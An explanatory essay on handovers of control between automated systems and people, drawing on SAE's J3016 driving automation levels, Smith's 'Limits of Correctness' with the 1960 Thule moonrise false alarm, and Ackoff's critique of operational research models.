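# Narrow machine models and wide human context at the handover between automation and people

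## What is a handover between a machine and a person?

In automation, a handover is the transfer of control or of a decision from a machine to a person, or the reverse. Handovers happen on flight decks, on ships, in chemical plant control rooms and, increasingly, in ordinary cars. Older approaches to automation made little provision for them. In 1951 Fitts and colleagues listed what people do better (judging, improvising) and what machines do better (repetition, force, speed), and engineers used such lists to assign each task permanently to one or the other. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, observe that fixed divisions suit places like factory floors, where a worker can start and stop the machine and a slow transfer does no harm. On a road, the division of work changes during the task, and a slow transfer can end in a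 crash.

Suppose a car is driving itself in dense motorway traffic while its owner answers email in the driver's seat. A serious crash has blocked the road ahead, and police officers on foot are waving every vehicle off at the next exit. The car sounds an alert, and the owner takes the wheel and follows an officer's signal onto the slip road. This is close to an example in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering document, usually called J3016, that defines the "levels" of driving automation.

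The car bases its decisions on a model, a simplified description of the world that designers wrote or a program learned from data. For a traffic-jam feature, the model needs to include lane lines, the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and perhaps a digital map. It may omit the officer's raised arm, or represent the officer only as a pedestrian standing in the road, because no designer can list everything that might appear on a motorway. The owner can also draw on situational context, which means the facts, purposes and circumstances that bear on a decision, whether or not the model represents them. Here, that context includes the crash, the officer's authority to overrule the painted lines, and the owner's reason for travelling. SAE International defines the "dynamic driving task" as the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, and excludes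 the choice of whether, when and where to go. A system could therefore perform this task perfectly without representing why anyone is in the car.

Designers also draw a system boundary, which separates the system from its environment. *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, by Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, starts its account of safety engineering from that boundary and acknowledges that people have long disagreed about which side of it the operator belongs on. If the boundary encloses only the car, a handover passes the problem out of the system to somebody else. If it encloses both car and driver, which the paper offers as an adequate working definition, the handover happens inside the system and its designers have to show that it works. Alexander and colleagues worry, however, that including exactly one responsible operator in the system gives everyone a single person to blame.

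The officer is outside the boundary whichever way it is drawn. SAE International considers a similar case, in which a police officer announces over a loudspeaker that drivers should ignore a stop sign. It classes that officer as someone who only creates conditions for the car's sensors to detect.

When the automation cannot continue, the fallback is for a person to take over or for the system to bring itself to a safer state. That state is usually what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash, such as parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. In the example, the car still works, so the owner doesn't need to stop and can complete the fallback by taking the wheel and driving up the slip road.

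The levels also depend on the operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather, speeds, hours of the day, and the presence of lane markings. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. The manufacturer sets the domain, sometimes for commercial rather than technical reasons, and the feature works as designed only while all the conditions hold.

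The point at which a vehicle leaves its domain is not clear-cut. SAE International describes a motorway feature that requires visible lane lines. Where the paint is faded for a short stretch, the feature continues by following the car in front or using its map, and it issues an alert if the paint stays faded for longer. The system determines when conditions have changed enough to require fallback. A vehicle can also get stuck well inside its domain, for example at unannounced roadworks that it cannot find a way past. The domain specifies the conditions for operation, but the model may not cover everything that can occur under those conditions.

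### Who must take over at Levels 2, 3 and 4

J3016 has six levels, from 0 (no driving automation) to 5 (automation wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive). They classify features, so one car may offer a Level 2 feature on country roads and a Level 4 feature in a car park. The levels differ in the role the design gives the person, and the middle ones matter most for handovers.

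At Level 2 the feature steers, accelerates and brakes, but it can recognise only some of the events on the road. The person remains the driver, watches everything, and corrects the feature when it goes wrong. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of the taxonomy, gives a good rule of thumb: anyone with a duty to pay attention is still driving. Many motorists already have this arrangement. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* gives a penetration rate of 70.5 per cent for Level 2 systems in Chinese passenger vehicles, from ministry data released in July 2026.

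At Level 3 the system does the whole driving task within its domain, and the person becomes a "fallback-ready user", who must be able to drive and must respond when the system issues a request to intervene. J3016 states that the user "need not supervise" a Level 3 system while it is running, but secondary accounts often get this level wrong. For example, *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (Frizell and Weir, 2024), a paper about warships that borrows the car levels, describes it as "Automation in control but driver monitoring required".

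The user must be receptive, which is different from monitoring. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having watched it beforehand. If a tyre bursts, the user should feel the car pull to one side and act, with or without an alert, but the user has no duty to notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror.

Correcting the definition does not answer Frizell and Weir's main complaint, that the person has to step in quickly and in bad conditions. If anything, a driver who is allowed to look away has more to catch up on before taking over.

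At Level 4 the system also performs the fallback, so the person on board is a passenger and may sleep. If the motorway ends and nobody takes the wheel, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition. At Level 2 the driver must take over immediately whenever the need arises, at Level 3 the fallback-ready user must take over on request or after an evident failure, and at Level 4 nobody is required to take over, though someone may need to drive to finish the trip.

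These design statements describe what ought to happen. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International concedes that no set of tests could verify it conclusively. Under the taxonomy, a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. The level therefore assigns responsibility for the takeover without establishing that the person can carry it out.

The line between Levels 3 and 4 has needed repeated explanation. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists clarifying it first among the changes to J3016. The revised text remains current. In September 2026, BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the British catalogue entry for J3016's ISO counterpart, listed it as current but under review. J3016 imposes no requirements, but governments have begun to set them. China's mandatory safety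 standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Global Times.

### Kinds of handover

Some handovers are planned. The map shows where a motorway ends, so a Level 4 motorway feature can alert the passenger shortly beforehand that it is time to drive. SAE International does not call this alert a "request to intervene", because safety does not depend on the passenger's response. Frizell and Weir regard the planned handover as the workable kind, because the driver has a chance to re-engage with the task before taking control, and the vehicle can pull over if the driver isn't ready.

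The handover near the police diversion is different because the crash was not on any map, so the system requests the handover at short notice. At Level 3, J3016 requires the system to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request and to give the user enough time to respond appropriately, but it gives no more exact figure. The equivalent on Frizell and Weir's warship is battle damage, when a sailor suddenly has to take over an automated job that may be a secondary duty for them.

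A failure can also force the handover. J3016 describes a lane-keeping feature whose camera stops working. The warning appears on the console just as the feature switches off, and the driver has to steer immediately. A Level 3 system that loses a radar sensor instead slows the car, issues a request and keeps driving for several seconds, much like the short-notice request at the diversion. The two kinds of handover therefore overlap, and the practical difference is whether the machine can keep operating while the person gets ready.

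The extreme case is what Merat and Louw call a "silent" failure, in which the automation stops without a takeover warning, perhaps because lane markings have disappeared in a way its designer did not anticipate. The person then has to discover that a handover has taken place. In a simulator study they report, drivers who had a visual side task took longer to discover this, and strayed from their lane more often, than drivers whose task kept their eyes on the road.

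The person may also take over without being asked. This is a form of override, a person's decision to replace the machine's output with their own. The owner in the motorway example might have seen the blue lights half a mile back and taken the wheel before any alert. A Level 3 system has to give up control when the user asks. SAE International's reason is that the user may feel a fault, such as broken suspension, that the system is not monitoring.

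A Level 4 system may delay the handover. If it is halfway round a tight bend, it can release the steering gradually. If it is in a high-speed convoy with small gaps, it can leave the convoy first, because a human driver might not manage those gaps safely. Some vehicles have no driver controls, so a passenger can at most demand a stop.

Merat and Louw, following Flemisch and colleagues, distinguish responsibility, which is what a party is accountable for, from authority, which is what it may do. A handover should transfer both together, but an unrequested handover can separate them. Merat and Louw also ask, but do not answer, whether a system that is working properly should cede control to an impaired driver who asks for it.

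In the return handover, the person gives the task back to the machine. Once past the crash, the owner rejoins the motorway and presses a button. A Level 3 or 4 system permits this only within its operational design domain. J3016 does not require this check for Level 2 features, and the driver judges whether the road is suitable.

The return of control to the car is easy to overlook because it usually feels like relief. But the owner may have learned something on the diversion, for instance from an officer who mentioned that the next junction is also closed, and pressing a button doesn't pass that information to the car. Unless the closure is on the map, the car starts again with only its sensors and its model.

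### What the person has to build up

A person who takes over needs a hand on the wheel and an understanding of the situation, for which the standard term is situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, as Frizell and Weir report it, has three levels, which are unrelated to SAE's levels. The person first perceives the things and events around them in time and space, then comprehends what they mean, and then projects what they will do.

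For the owner in the motorway traffic, perception is seeing a figure in a bright jacket with one arm out. Comprehension is understanding that this is a police officer, that the gesture applies to this lane, and that it overrides the markings. Projection is expecting the lorry alongside to cut across towards the same exit. A driver can perceive the figure without comprehending the gesture, and probably will for a moment after looking up from a screen.

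Frizell and Weir insist that situation awareness exists only in the operator's mind, although the design of the system affects it. How long it takes to form depends on the operator's experience and state of mind and on how complicated or strange the situation is. Several seconds' notice may be ample on an empty road but far too little at a crash scene, which is why notice matters so much in distinguishing one kind of handover from another.

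A car has no situation awareness in this sense, but comparing it with the car's model is still useful. J3016 gives a simple example of the gap between the two. A driverless Level 4 vehicle detects an object in its lane that appears too large to drive over, and stops. A remote assistant, a person who advises such vehicles from a distance, looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle does all the driving throughout, so only a decision passes to the person and back, not control. The machine's part is a deferral, which means that it passes a case to a person instead of acting on it.

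Both parties in that exchange had the same camera pictures, but the machine registered an obstacle of a certain size and the person saw a bag. That difference decided whether the vehicle moved. The person happened to be right, and had a stationary vehicle and time to look. The owner on the motorway has neither, and at a hurried glance could mistake a real obstacle for a bag. What happens when two parties who represent the same situation differently must pass it between them?

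## Why does an automated system work from a narrow model?

In J3016's example, the driverless vehicle stopped because the bag looked too large to drive over. A person would also consider what the object was and how much it weighed. A machine can use such facts only if somebody has chosen to represent them or has trained it on examples where they matter.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and Stanford, worked out the consequences of this in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The US Defense Department was then spending millions of dollars on "program verification", the attempt to prove mathematically that a program is correct. Smith concluded that such proofs could not make it safe for computers to decide on a missile launch within seconds.

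### What a proof of correctness compares

Smith begins by observing that designers form a model of a problem before they write a program. For a system that gives patients a drug, they have to model how fast the body absorbs it. They might make the rate proportional to the patient's weight, to body surface area, or to a more complicated function of weight, age and sex, but they will leave out other facts, such as the patient's taste in music. Smith considers such omissions necessary, because a model that left nothing out would be as unmanageable as the world itself.

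To prove a program correct, designers need two descriptions in the terms of that model. The specification describes what the system should achieve, and the program describes how. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification requires one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program gives directions, such as four blocks north and then a right turn. A proof of correctness shows that any system that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Smith prefers to call this "relative consistency", because it compares two descriptions of a very similar kind. If the model omits a closed bridge, both descriptions omit it too, and the proof still holds.

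Smith argued that an automated system works from a model but acts on the whole world. A dosing system injects a drug into a whole patient, including whatever the designers left out of the model. Its success therefore depends on how well the model fits the world, which a proof of the program's correctness doesn't cover. Logicians have a well-developed "model theory" of how descriptions relate to a model, but Smith thought that nobody yet had a theory of how models relate to the world.

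A mistake can also enter when the specification fails to capture what its author wanted. Smith imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors. Its specification is:

Given C, produce A and B such that A × B = C.

The programmer writes a program that tries pairs until one works and proves that the program meets the specification. The programmer then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7. The program returns 1 and 14, which satisfies the specification because 1 × 14 = 14, and it will return 1 and C for every other number as well. The programmer wanted to exclude 1 but forgot to write that down. Adding the conditions A ≠ 1 and B ≠ 1 blocks this answer, but −1 and −14 still pass, because (−1) × (−14) = 14. Smith's example ends there, but adding more conditions creates further problems. If both numbers must exceed 1, then 2.5 and 5.6 qualify, and if both must also be whole numbers, a prime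 such as 13 has no answer.

Arithmetic is an easy case because the programmer can see at a glance that 1 and 14 are useless, whereas the designers of a radar station have to anticipate what might appear in the sky.

### The moonrise at Thule

Smith's main illustration is the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of American radars for detecting Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the US Air Defense Command, the Air Force's 1957 requirement was for a network that would work in all weathers, aim at 100 per cent reliability, and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The first site, at Thule in Greenland, reached initial operational capability on 1 October 1960.

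Four days later it reported a massive Soviet attack. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, gives its certainty as 99.9 per cent. The radar had picked up the rising moon. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* puts the moon 240,000 miles away and the echo's round trip at 2.6 seconds. Ray gives the search radar's estimated range as 2,500 nautical miles, and an echo from that distance would return in about three hundredths of a second. A radar that sends pulses in quick succession can match a late echo to the wrong pulse and place a distant object much too near, which may be why the moon registered as a target.

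Wright reports that nobody had considered this problem during the design. Such powerful radars were new. DDRE (1961), a missile-defence assessment from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, notes that a radar echo from the moon had been remarkable only a few years earlier, but such echoes were now numerous and powerful. Thule also lacked a separate tracking radar, described by Ray, that might have helped because its functions included reducing false alarms. Budget limits had kept it out of the site's first phase, and construction of one began only that October.

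Accounts of the human response differ. Smith describes an informal conference at which common sense prevailed, because international tension was fairly low, the system was brand new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. In Time's version, bombers stood ready on the runways, and an engineer woken by the hunt for an explanation worked out the cause from a description over the telephone. Wright found that some sources report calm and others a "sense of panic". The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) records only that people quickly understood the report to be false. The cause of the alarm is therefore better established than people's reasons for dismissing it. If Smith's version is right, they relied partly on facts that radar could not provide, such as Khrushchev's travel plans.

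Proving the program correct would probably have made no difference, because a specification written in the same terms as the program would also have left out the moon. According to Time, the radars met every specification and worked too well on this occasion.

Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that Smith generalised too far. For some purely mathematical tasks, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two small whole numbers, people can establish that the requirement is right, and after a proof only hardware faults could cause a failure. Ladkin also denies that leaving things out must distort a description, since "My jacket is red" is true whether or not the speaker mentions the pockets. He argues that if designers had access to the world only through their models, they could never judge whether a model resembled the world.

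These objections limit Smith's argument, and Smith treats mathematics as a special case. But Ladkin grants that for a drug dispenser or a missile warning system, nobody may be able to determine precisely whether the system's function matches what its users intend. An abstraction can also be true but unsafe to act on. At Thule, something large was coming over the horizon, and that accurate but incomplete description was enough to set off an attack warning.

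### Where designers draw the boundary

Designers set the boundary of an automated system's model when they choose variables, fit sensors, assume certain conditions and set an objective. Traffic lights are a useful example because Smith noticed two ways in which ordinary ones go wrong.

Suppose the program that controls a junction has variables only for whether a vehicle is waiting on each road and how long the current light has lasted. It treats an ambulance like any other vehicle and doesn't detect a child on the kerb. Even a skilled programmer couldn't make the timing respond to either, because the program has no variables that distinguish an ambulance or represent a child.

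A variable also needs something to measure it. The traffic lights Smith describes detect vehicles with metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle often contains too little iron to trigger them. When that happens, the program's "vehicle waiting" variable stays at "no" even though a cyclist is waiting.

Smith also once saw a tractor still halfway across a junction when the cross traffic got its green light, because the signal timing assumed a faster vehicle. Better detectors at the stop line would not have helped, since the fault was an assumption about conditions. The Air Force also made assumptions about conditions when it named meteors and the atmosphere as sources of false alarms.

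Assumptions can also go out of date. In *Beyond the boundaries*, Judge and Elahi describe a power cut in August 2019 that followed a lightning strike and affected more than a million users in England. Reviews of the incident suggested that software and design codes developed for largely centralised generation might not match a network that now included many small generators.

An operational design domain is an attempt to write down the conditions an automated system is designed to work in. J3016's example of a military-base vehicle has limits on place, daylight and speed. These are easy to check, but the vehicle can be within all of them while a soldier is redirecting traffic by hand, which the limits don't cover.

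Smith doubts that a list of requirements could ever be complete. He imagines ordering a refrigerator from an outside supplier. The contract specifies an internal temperature of 3 to 6 degrees Celsius and a power draw of no more than 200 watts. The buyer also assumes that the refrigerator will weigh less than a ton and won't fling out projectiles when someone opens the door. A customer could also put a working toaster inside and complain that the temperature is wrong. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which Smith thought the programs of 1985 lacked entirely.

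The objective determines what counts as success. If the junction program minimises average waiting time, it may leave one driver on a quiet side road for many minutes, because a single long wait hardly affects the average. In a large organisation, the objective can also change as it passes from one office to the next. Smith describes a chain that starts with citizens who want peace and a president who takes this to require a strong defence, and ends with a technician who has to write a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. The technician can do this perfectly even if nobody has settled whether it serves peace.

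Judge and Elahi stress that where people draw a system's boundary depends on who is analysing it and why. A biologist may see a forest as an ecosystem, while a forester may see it as a stock of growing trees, and neither is wrong. They also find that some people often already know what lies beyond a boundary, but the decision-makers haven't heard or heeded them.

### How training data draws it instead

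With a learned system, engineers still choose sensors and an objective, but they don't write most of the rules. The training examples do much of the work that a list of variables and conditions does in a hand-written program. Suppose a team wants a camera system to tell cars, cyclists and pedestrians apart. The team collects n images, x₁ to xₙ, and attaches a label yᵢ to each image xᵢ. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, written θ, to make the average error over the collection as small as possible:

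(1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ; θ) is the program's answer for an image, and L measures how far that answer is from the label.

Every term in the sum comes from the collection. If the team took no pictures in snow, mistakes in snow don't add to the total, so training does nothing directly to reduce them. The program may still work in snow if snowy streets look enough like the streets in the collection, but a low average error is not evidence that it will.

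The labels also limit the system. With only three available, it must class a police officer directing traffic as a car, a cyclist or a pedestrian, even if the collection contains thousands of officers. Many such systems convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so one with these three labels would divide all the probability among three wrong answers if it were shown a horse.

Training can also make a program depend on things that nobody chose. If the photographers found most of their cyclists in summer, the program may partly rely on strong sunlight to recognise a cyclist. The boundary is then harder to inspect than it was at Thule, where somebody could have read the requirement and noticed that it mentioned meteors but not the moon. Engineers have to work out a trained program's boundary from what the training set contains and how the finished program behaves.

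### The literal-minded machine

Dekker and Woods (2024), in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*, call automation "literal-minded" when it cannot tell whether its model matches the world around it. Such a system can take an action that is right for the world in its model but harmful in the real one. They trace this warning to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1950. Even an advanced machine can be literal-minded. Thule's equipment could detect an echo from 240,000 miles away, but it could not register that the echo came from a kind of object its designers had left out of its model.

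In a slide from *Releasing the Adaptive Power of Human Systems* (2015), David Woods describes the human role as repairing the "context gap" between the model and the world. He takes from Wiener the contrast between artificial agents, which are literal-minded and disconnected from the world, and people, who are sensitive to context and have a stake in what happens.

Some automated systems are probably less literal-minded than others. Smith describes an industrial robot that reaches for a wheel assembly on a conveyor belt and can use video or force sensors to check how well its model matched the assembly's real position. This exposes one kind of mismatch, as long as a failed grasp does little damage and the robot can try again, but a missile launch allows no second attempt.

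Dekker and Woods also argue that engineers define "the automation" too narrowly, counting the control software but leaving out the sensors that feed it, the alerts, and the controls people can use to redirect it. By that definition, software that acts on a false sensor reading has not failed, and many people claimed this about the Boeing 737 MAX's software after the plane's two fatal crashes. Dekker and Woods think this narrow definition leads engineers to overestimate reliability and underestimate the need for supervision.

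Thule depended on equipment outside the radar too. Smith reports that when people first recognised the moon problem, an attempt to override it failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. According to Ray, a second main communications route became fully operational in September 1961, almost a year later. Testing only the radar and its computers would not have revealed that weakness.

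### Why designers keep models narrow

Designers still have good reasons to keep a model small. One is that each extra yes-or-no fact in the model doubles the number of states to test. Ladkin borrows a picture from the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, in which n independent statements, each true or false, describe the world completely. The world then has 2ⁿ possible states and, over m moments, 2ᵐⁿ possible histories. Ten statements give 1,024 states, which a team could test one by one. Over three moments, ten statements give 2³⁰ histories, or about a billion, and twenty give about a billion billion.

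A boundary also makes a promise of safe operation specific enough to check. Testers can drive the military-base vehicle along every road on the base, and an assessor can approve it for daylight but not for night. If the claim were that the vehicle drives safely anywhere, testers would have no such list of places to try. Certification depends on this kind of limit, though a certificate can't guarantee that nothing unexpected will happen within the boundary.

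Smith accepts that some subjects suit formal models better than others. He borrows the phrase "systematic domains" from the computer scientist Terry Winograd for areas whose relevant objects and relationships are regular and known in advance. Warehouse stock and the flight paths of arriving aircraft come fairly close, but negotiations between enemies do not. Smith also thinks it is worth trying to prove a program correct, because doing so forces designers to set out their model explicitly, and they often find bugs in the process.

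But tests can share the model's omissions. Engineers build a simulation from a model, so passing the tests may show only that a program suits that model. Smith places more trust in long use in the real setting, where failures can be tolerated. They could be at Thule, where real use exposed the moon problem within days, and Wright reports that scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks. Smith hoped that the missile defence system the United States was planning in 1985 would never have a real trial.

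Human operators complicate the case for narrowness. Designers can exclude human intervention and gain confidence in how the machine will behave, or they can allow it so that somebody can correct the machine's mistakes. Smith saw this as a dilemma because he thought little could be proved about human behaviour. Ladkin answers that a specification can be conditional, stating how the system will behave if the operator follows the specified procedure. The logic is sound, but as Ladkin acknowledges, it is harder to ensure that the operator will follow the procedure. Whether the operator will do so is often the main uncertainty at a handover.

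### People reason from partial models too

Smith argues that all reasoning leaves things out, so he rejects the idea that machines are confined to models while people deal with the world directly. He thinks the idea of a person deciding within seconds whether to "annihilate Europe" should worry us for much the same reasons as the idea of a computer doing so. He suggested that treaty negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down.

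The difference Smith sees is in what we expect of people. We want soldiers to interpret orders in light of the situation, and a court martial may punish one who obeys an order to murder civilians. We call people who use this kind of judgment reliable or responsible, but we don't assume that all their decisions are correct. Smith cites the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the design allowed considerable human intervention but the operators failed to act appropriately.

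Woods contrasts literal-minded machines with context-sensitive people, but context can also mislead people. Wright warns that they might read ambiguous warning data differently when tensions are high. In October 1960 the political situation gave officials a reason to doubt the alarm that the moon had set off on the radar, but a crisis could have given them a reason to believe it.

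## What did Ackoff argue about models and real problems?

Six years before Smith's paper on program correctness, Russell Ackoff (1919–2009) published a similar argument about the models that managers use. His field was operational research (OR), which Americans call operations research. Its practitioners use scientific methods, often including mathematical models, to advise organisations on decisions such as how to schedule deliveries or how large a factory to build. Churchman, Ackoff and Arnoff (1957), in *Introduction to Operations Research*, trace the field to military problems in wartime England and say it gained a firm foothold in American industry in 1951.

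Ackoff helped to found operations research (OR), the profession he later attacked. In the obituary *Memories of Russ Ackoff (1919-2009)* (INFORMS, 2009), Heiner Müller-Merbach recounts that Ackoff studied architecture, took a doctorate in the philosophy of science, and helped to set up one of the first university departments of OR. In 1956 he became president of the Operations Research Society of America, which INFORMS later succeeded.

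### What Ackoff still accepted in 1968

Ackoff and Sasieni (1968), in *Fundamentals of Operations Research*, gave OR models a simple general form. A measure of performance, U, depends on variables the organisation controls, x, and on variables it doesn't control, y. In symbols:

U = f(x, y)

Extra equations or inequalities limit the values x can take. Optimising the model means finding the x that gives the best U for the given y.

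Suppose a city's bus company wants the cheapest timetable it can run with forty buses. Then U is the daily cost, x is the timetable, and y includes fuel prices, passenger numbers and road conditions. The cheapest timetable that needs no more than forty buses is the model optimum, the action that scores best in the model.

Ackoff and Sasieni warned that an optimum of this kind is the best solution only to the problem as the model describes it. No model describes a problem exactly, so in their view its optimum is never the single best solution to the real problem. They still held that a good model's optimum is a good approximation to the real optimum and, in any event, much better than the procedure it replaces. They also wanted researchers to check the model against reality, compare the predicted results with those of the existing procedure, and watch for changes that would put the solution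 out of date.

Both claims are slightly too strong. The bus company's model could leave out the colour of the buses and still find the best timetable, so an inexact model can have the right optimum. The optimum of a bad enough model could also be worse than the current timetable. *Overview of the Operations Research Modeling Approach* (2015), a reposted textbook passage, makes the more careful claim that nobody can guarantee a model's optimum will be best in practice, because the model is idealised. Mainstream OR therefore accepts the basic point, so Ackoff's later quarrel with the field has to rest on more than the fact that models are inexact.

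### What he attacked in the 1970s

Ackoff's *Optimization+objectivity=opt out* (1977) opened the first volume of the *European Journal of Operational Research*. Its title names the two habits he blamed for the decline of operational research (OR), optimisation and the pursuit of objectivity. He returned to both in two talks at the British OR Society's 1978 conference in York. One became *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979), in which he called American OR "dead even though it has yet to be buried" and argued that only a complete rethinking of the field could cure these faults.

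Ackoff blamed academic OR, and partly himself because he had helped to start it. In passages reproduced in *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (McGee's Musings, 2003), he complains that by the mid-1960s most American courses were run by academics who had never practised. The field had been shaped in its first two decades by the situations it faced, but it had come to choose situations to suit its techniques.

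In *The futures of OR*, Pidd (2001), a later president of the OR Society, writes that Ackoff made clear in his York talks that he was largely criticizing mathematical OR in American universities, and that he did not deny the value of OR for tactical jobs such as scheduling. Ackoff would presumably have objected to the bus timetable only if the company took it for an answer to its troubles.

### From a mess to an optimum

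The company's troubles might be that it is losing money, passengers are leaving because the buses run late, drivers are resigning over bad shifts, the council is about to close a bridge, and the hospital wants a night service. Ackoff called such a situation a "mess", meaning a changing set of problems that affect one another. In the 1979 paper, he argued that managers always face messes, never independent problems. Ramage and Shipp (2020), in *Russell Ackoff*, date the idea to a 1974 book and report that his main example was city life, where health, crime, schooling, transport and racial tension all interact.

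Nobody can put a mess into an equation, so the analyst extracts a problem from it, such as how to run the buses at the lowest cost. The analyst then reduces that problem to a model with a few dozen variables, which a computer optimises. In a 1972 address quoted in the INFORMS obituary, Ackoff said of this sequence that "messes were murdered by reducing them to problems", problems by reducing them to models, and models by too much mathematics.

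The solution is optimal only for the model at the end of this sequence. The analyst left out the driver shortage when choosing which problem to extract, before anyone wrote an equation, so better mathematics at the last step won't bring it back. In the 1968 textbook, the main concern was whether the model fitted the problem, but by 1979 Ackoff was also asking whether the problem fitted the mess it was taken from.

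Ackoff thought that a model that left out part of a problem could make the problem worse. If the cheapest timetable depends on longer shifts, for example, more drivers may resign and the buses will run even later. His usual comparison was installing a Rolls-Royce engine in a Hyundai. The new engine is better than the old one, but the car may no longer run.

### Four complaints that need different repairs

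The simplest of Ackoff's several complaints is that models leave out relevant factors. For example, if a model omits the time a driver needs to lower a wheelchair ramp, the timetable will be too tight. The analyst can fix this by measuring the delay and adding a variable. OR had always accepted this kind of criticism, and Ackoff and Sasieni recommended broadening the problem that management first presented.

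Interactions between problems are harder to fix because they often cross departments. The bus company may treat resignations as a personnel matter and lateness as an engineering matter, with separate advisers for each. Ackoff blamed this habit on how universities divide knowledge. In the passages on McGee's Musings, he attributed much of the world's trouble to people dividing messes into single-discipline problems and treating each one separately.

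An optimum goes out of date when conditions change, as when the bridge closes. The 1968 remedy was to notice the change and recalculate. In 1979, as Pidd explains, Ackoff objected to the whole approach of "predict and prepare", in which analysts forecast the future and the organisation gets ready for it. He thought a successful organisation also acts on its surroundings. The bus company's model puts the bridge among the uncontrollable variables, y, but its managers could ask the council to delay the work or keep one lane open for buses. Classing a variable as uncontrollable is partly a decision, and people who use the model can miss that somebody made that decision.

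Ackoff's remaining complaint is that analysts treat values as given. Minimising cost, for example, is an aim someone chose, and a hospital cleaner who finishes at 2 a.m. might have chosen a different one. Ackoff thought many organisations pursue the wrong aims, and that pursuing them more efficiently only makes matters worse. Pidd similarly asks whom OR's promised improvement is for, since a decision that raises shareholder value may also put many people out of work. Ormerod and Ulrich (2013), in *Operational research and ethics*, credit C. West Churchman, Ackoff's former teacher and co-author, with the first systematic questioning of OR's value assumptions.

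A more detailed model helps a lot with omitted factors and somewhat with interactions, but even a perfectly accurate model can't determine whose costs should count.

### Absolve, resolve, solve or dissolve

Ackoff distinguished four things people can do with a problem. They can absolve it by leaving it alone, or resolve it by accepting an answer that is good enough but less than optimal. They can solve it by finding the optimum, which is what OR had set out to do. They can also dissolve it by redesigning whatever has the problem, or its environment, so that the problem no longer arises. In an essay he wrote after turning eighty, which Ramage and Shipp reprint, he called dissolving the best of the four.

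One of Ackoff's own projects can illustrate all four approaches. From 1968 he and his university colleagues worked with residents of Mantua, a poor black neighbourhood of Philadelphia, but the researchers did not know how to help. They could have absolved the problem by staying on campus, resolved it by offering whatever had satisfied some other district, or tried to solve it by surveying the residents and calculating the best programme. Instead they reversed the usual relationship. The residents studied the researchers and worked out how to use the university, so the researchers no longer had to guess. In 1970 Ackoff still used the word "solve" for this, but redesigning the relationship fits his later definition of dissolving a problem.

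Dissolving a problem, as Ackoff preferred, takes the authority to redesign the system, and the clerk who draws up a bus timetable can't redesign the city. Redesign also relies on a model, because the designers have to predict how the new arrangement will work, and they can leave things out just as an analyst can. Ackoff's partial answer to these difficulties was to involve more people in the design and never to treat it as finished.

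### The remedy in the second paper

Ackoff set out that answer in "Resurrecting the Future of Operational Research", also published in 1979. He wanted OR to replace "predict and prepare" with "design and invent", and to help organisations plan instead of handing them optimal solutions. Pidd picks out three features of this planning: people plan for themselves with support from OR staff, they keep revising the plan, and all levels of the organisation plan at the same time because each depends on the others.

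The central exercise is idealised redesign. Planners imagine that the organisation vanished overnight while its surroundings stayed the same, and design what they would replace it with today. The design must be technically feasible and able to survive in the real environment. *Idealized Design* (Ackoff, 1993) explains that planners can then concentrate on closing the gaps between the design and the existing organisation. At the bus company, drivers, passengers, hospital staff and managers would describe the service they want now. They might want smaller buses on demand at night, which no timetable for forty large buses could include.

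Ramage and Shipp list the stages Ackoff gave in 1981: describing the mess, choosing the ends, finding the means, working out the resources, and designing how to carry out the plan and check it. They add that the method does not require experts, which Ackoff saw as a strength.

Sims (1981) tried with colleagues to put Ackoff's suggestions into practice and described, in *The Practice of OR*, the obstacles facing anyone who did the same. The British researcher Jonathan Rosenhead preferred methods that keep future options open, and implicitly questioned whether working towards a single ideal future was realistic. Midgley (2017) later combined Ackoff's approach with Werner Ulrich's work for cases in which an ethical design needs the participation of marginalised people.

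### How operational researchers replied

Few of the replies claimed that the field was healthy. *OR/MS: Dead or Dying?* (1978) had asked whether it was dying before Ackoff did, and complained of academics who cared more about publishing than practical results. *The Last Mohicans of OR* (1979) treats an ongoing quarrel over the usefulness of queueing theory as a symptom of the field's problems, and urges the profession to debate Ackoff's challenge to OR as a whole.

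The disagreement was mainly about what follows for models. Quade opens *Predicting the Consequences* by comparing a model to a caricature, which is effective because it leaves out everything inessential. On this view, an omission counts against a model only once someone shows that it matters. *On the Squandering of Resources and Profits via Linear Programming* is closer to Ackoff's position. It distinguishes optimising a given system from designing an optimal one, and criticises OR for teaching students to optimise a system without asking where the system and its constraints came from.

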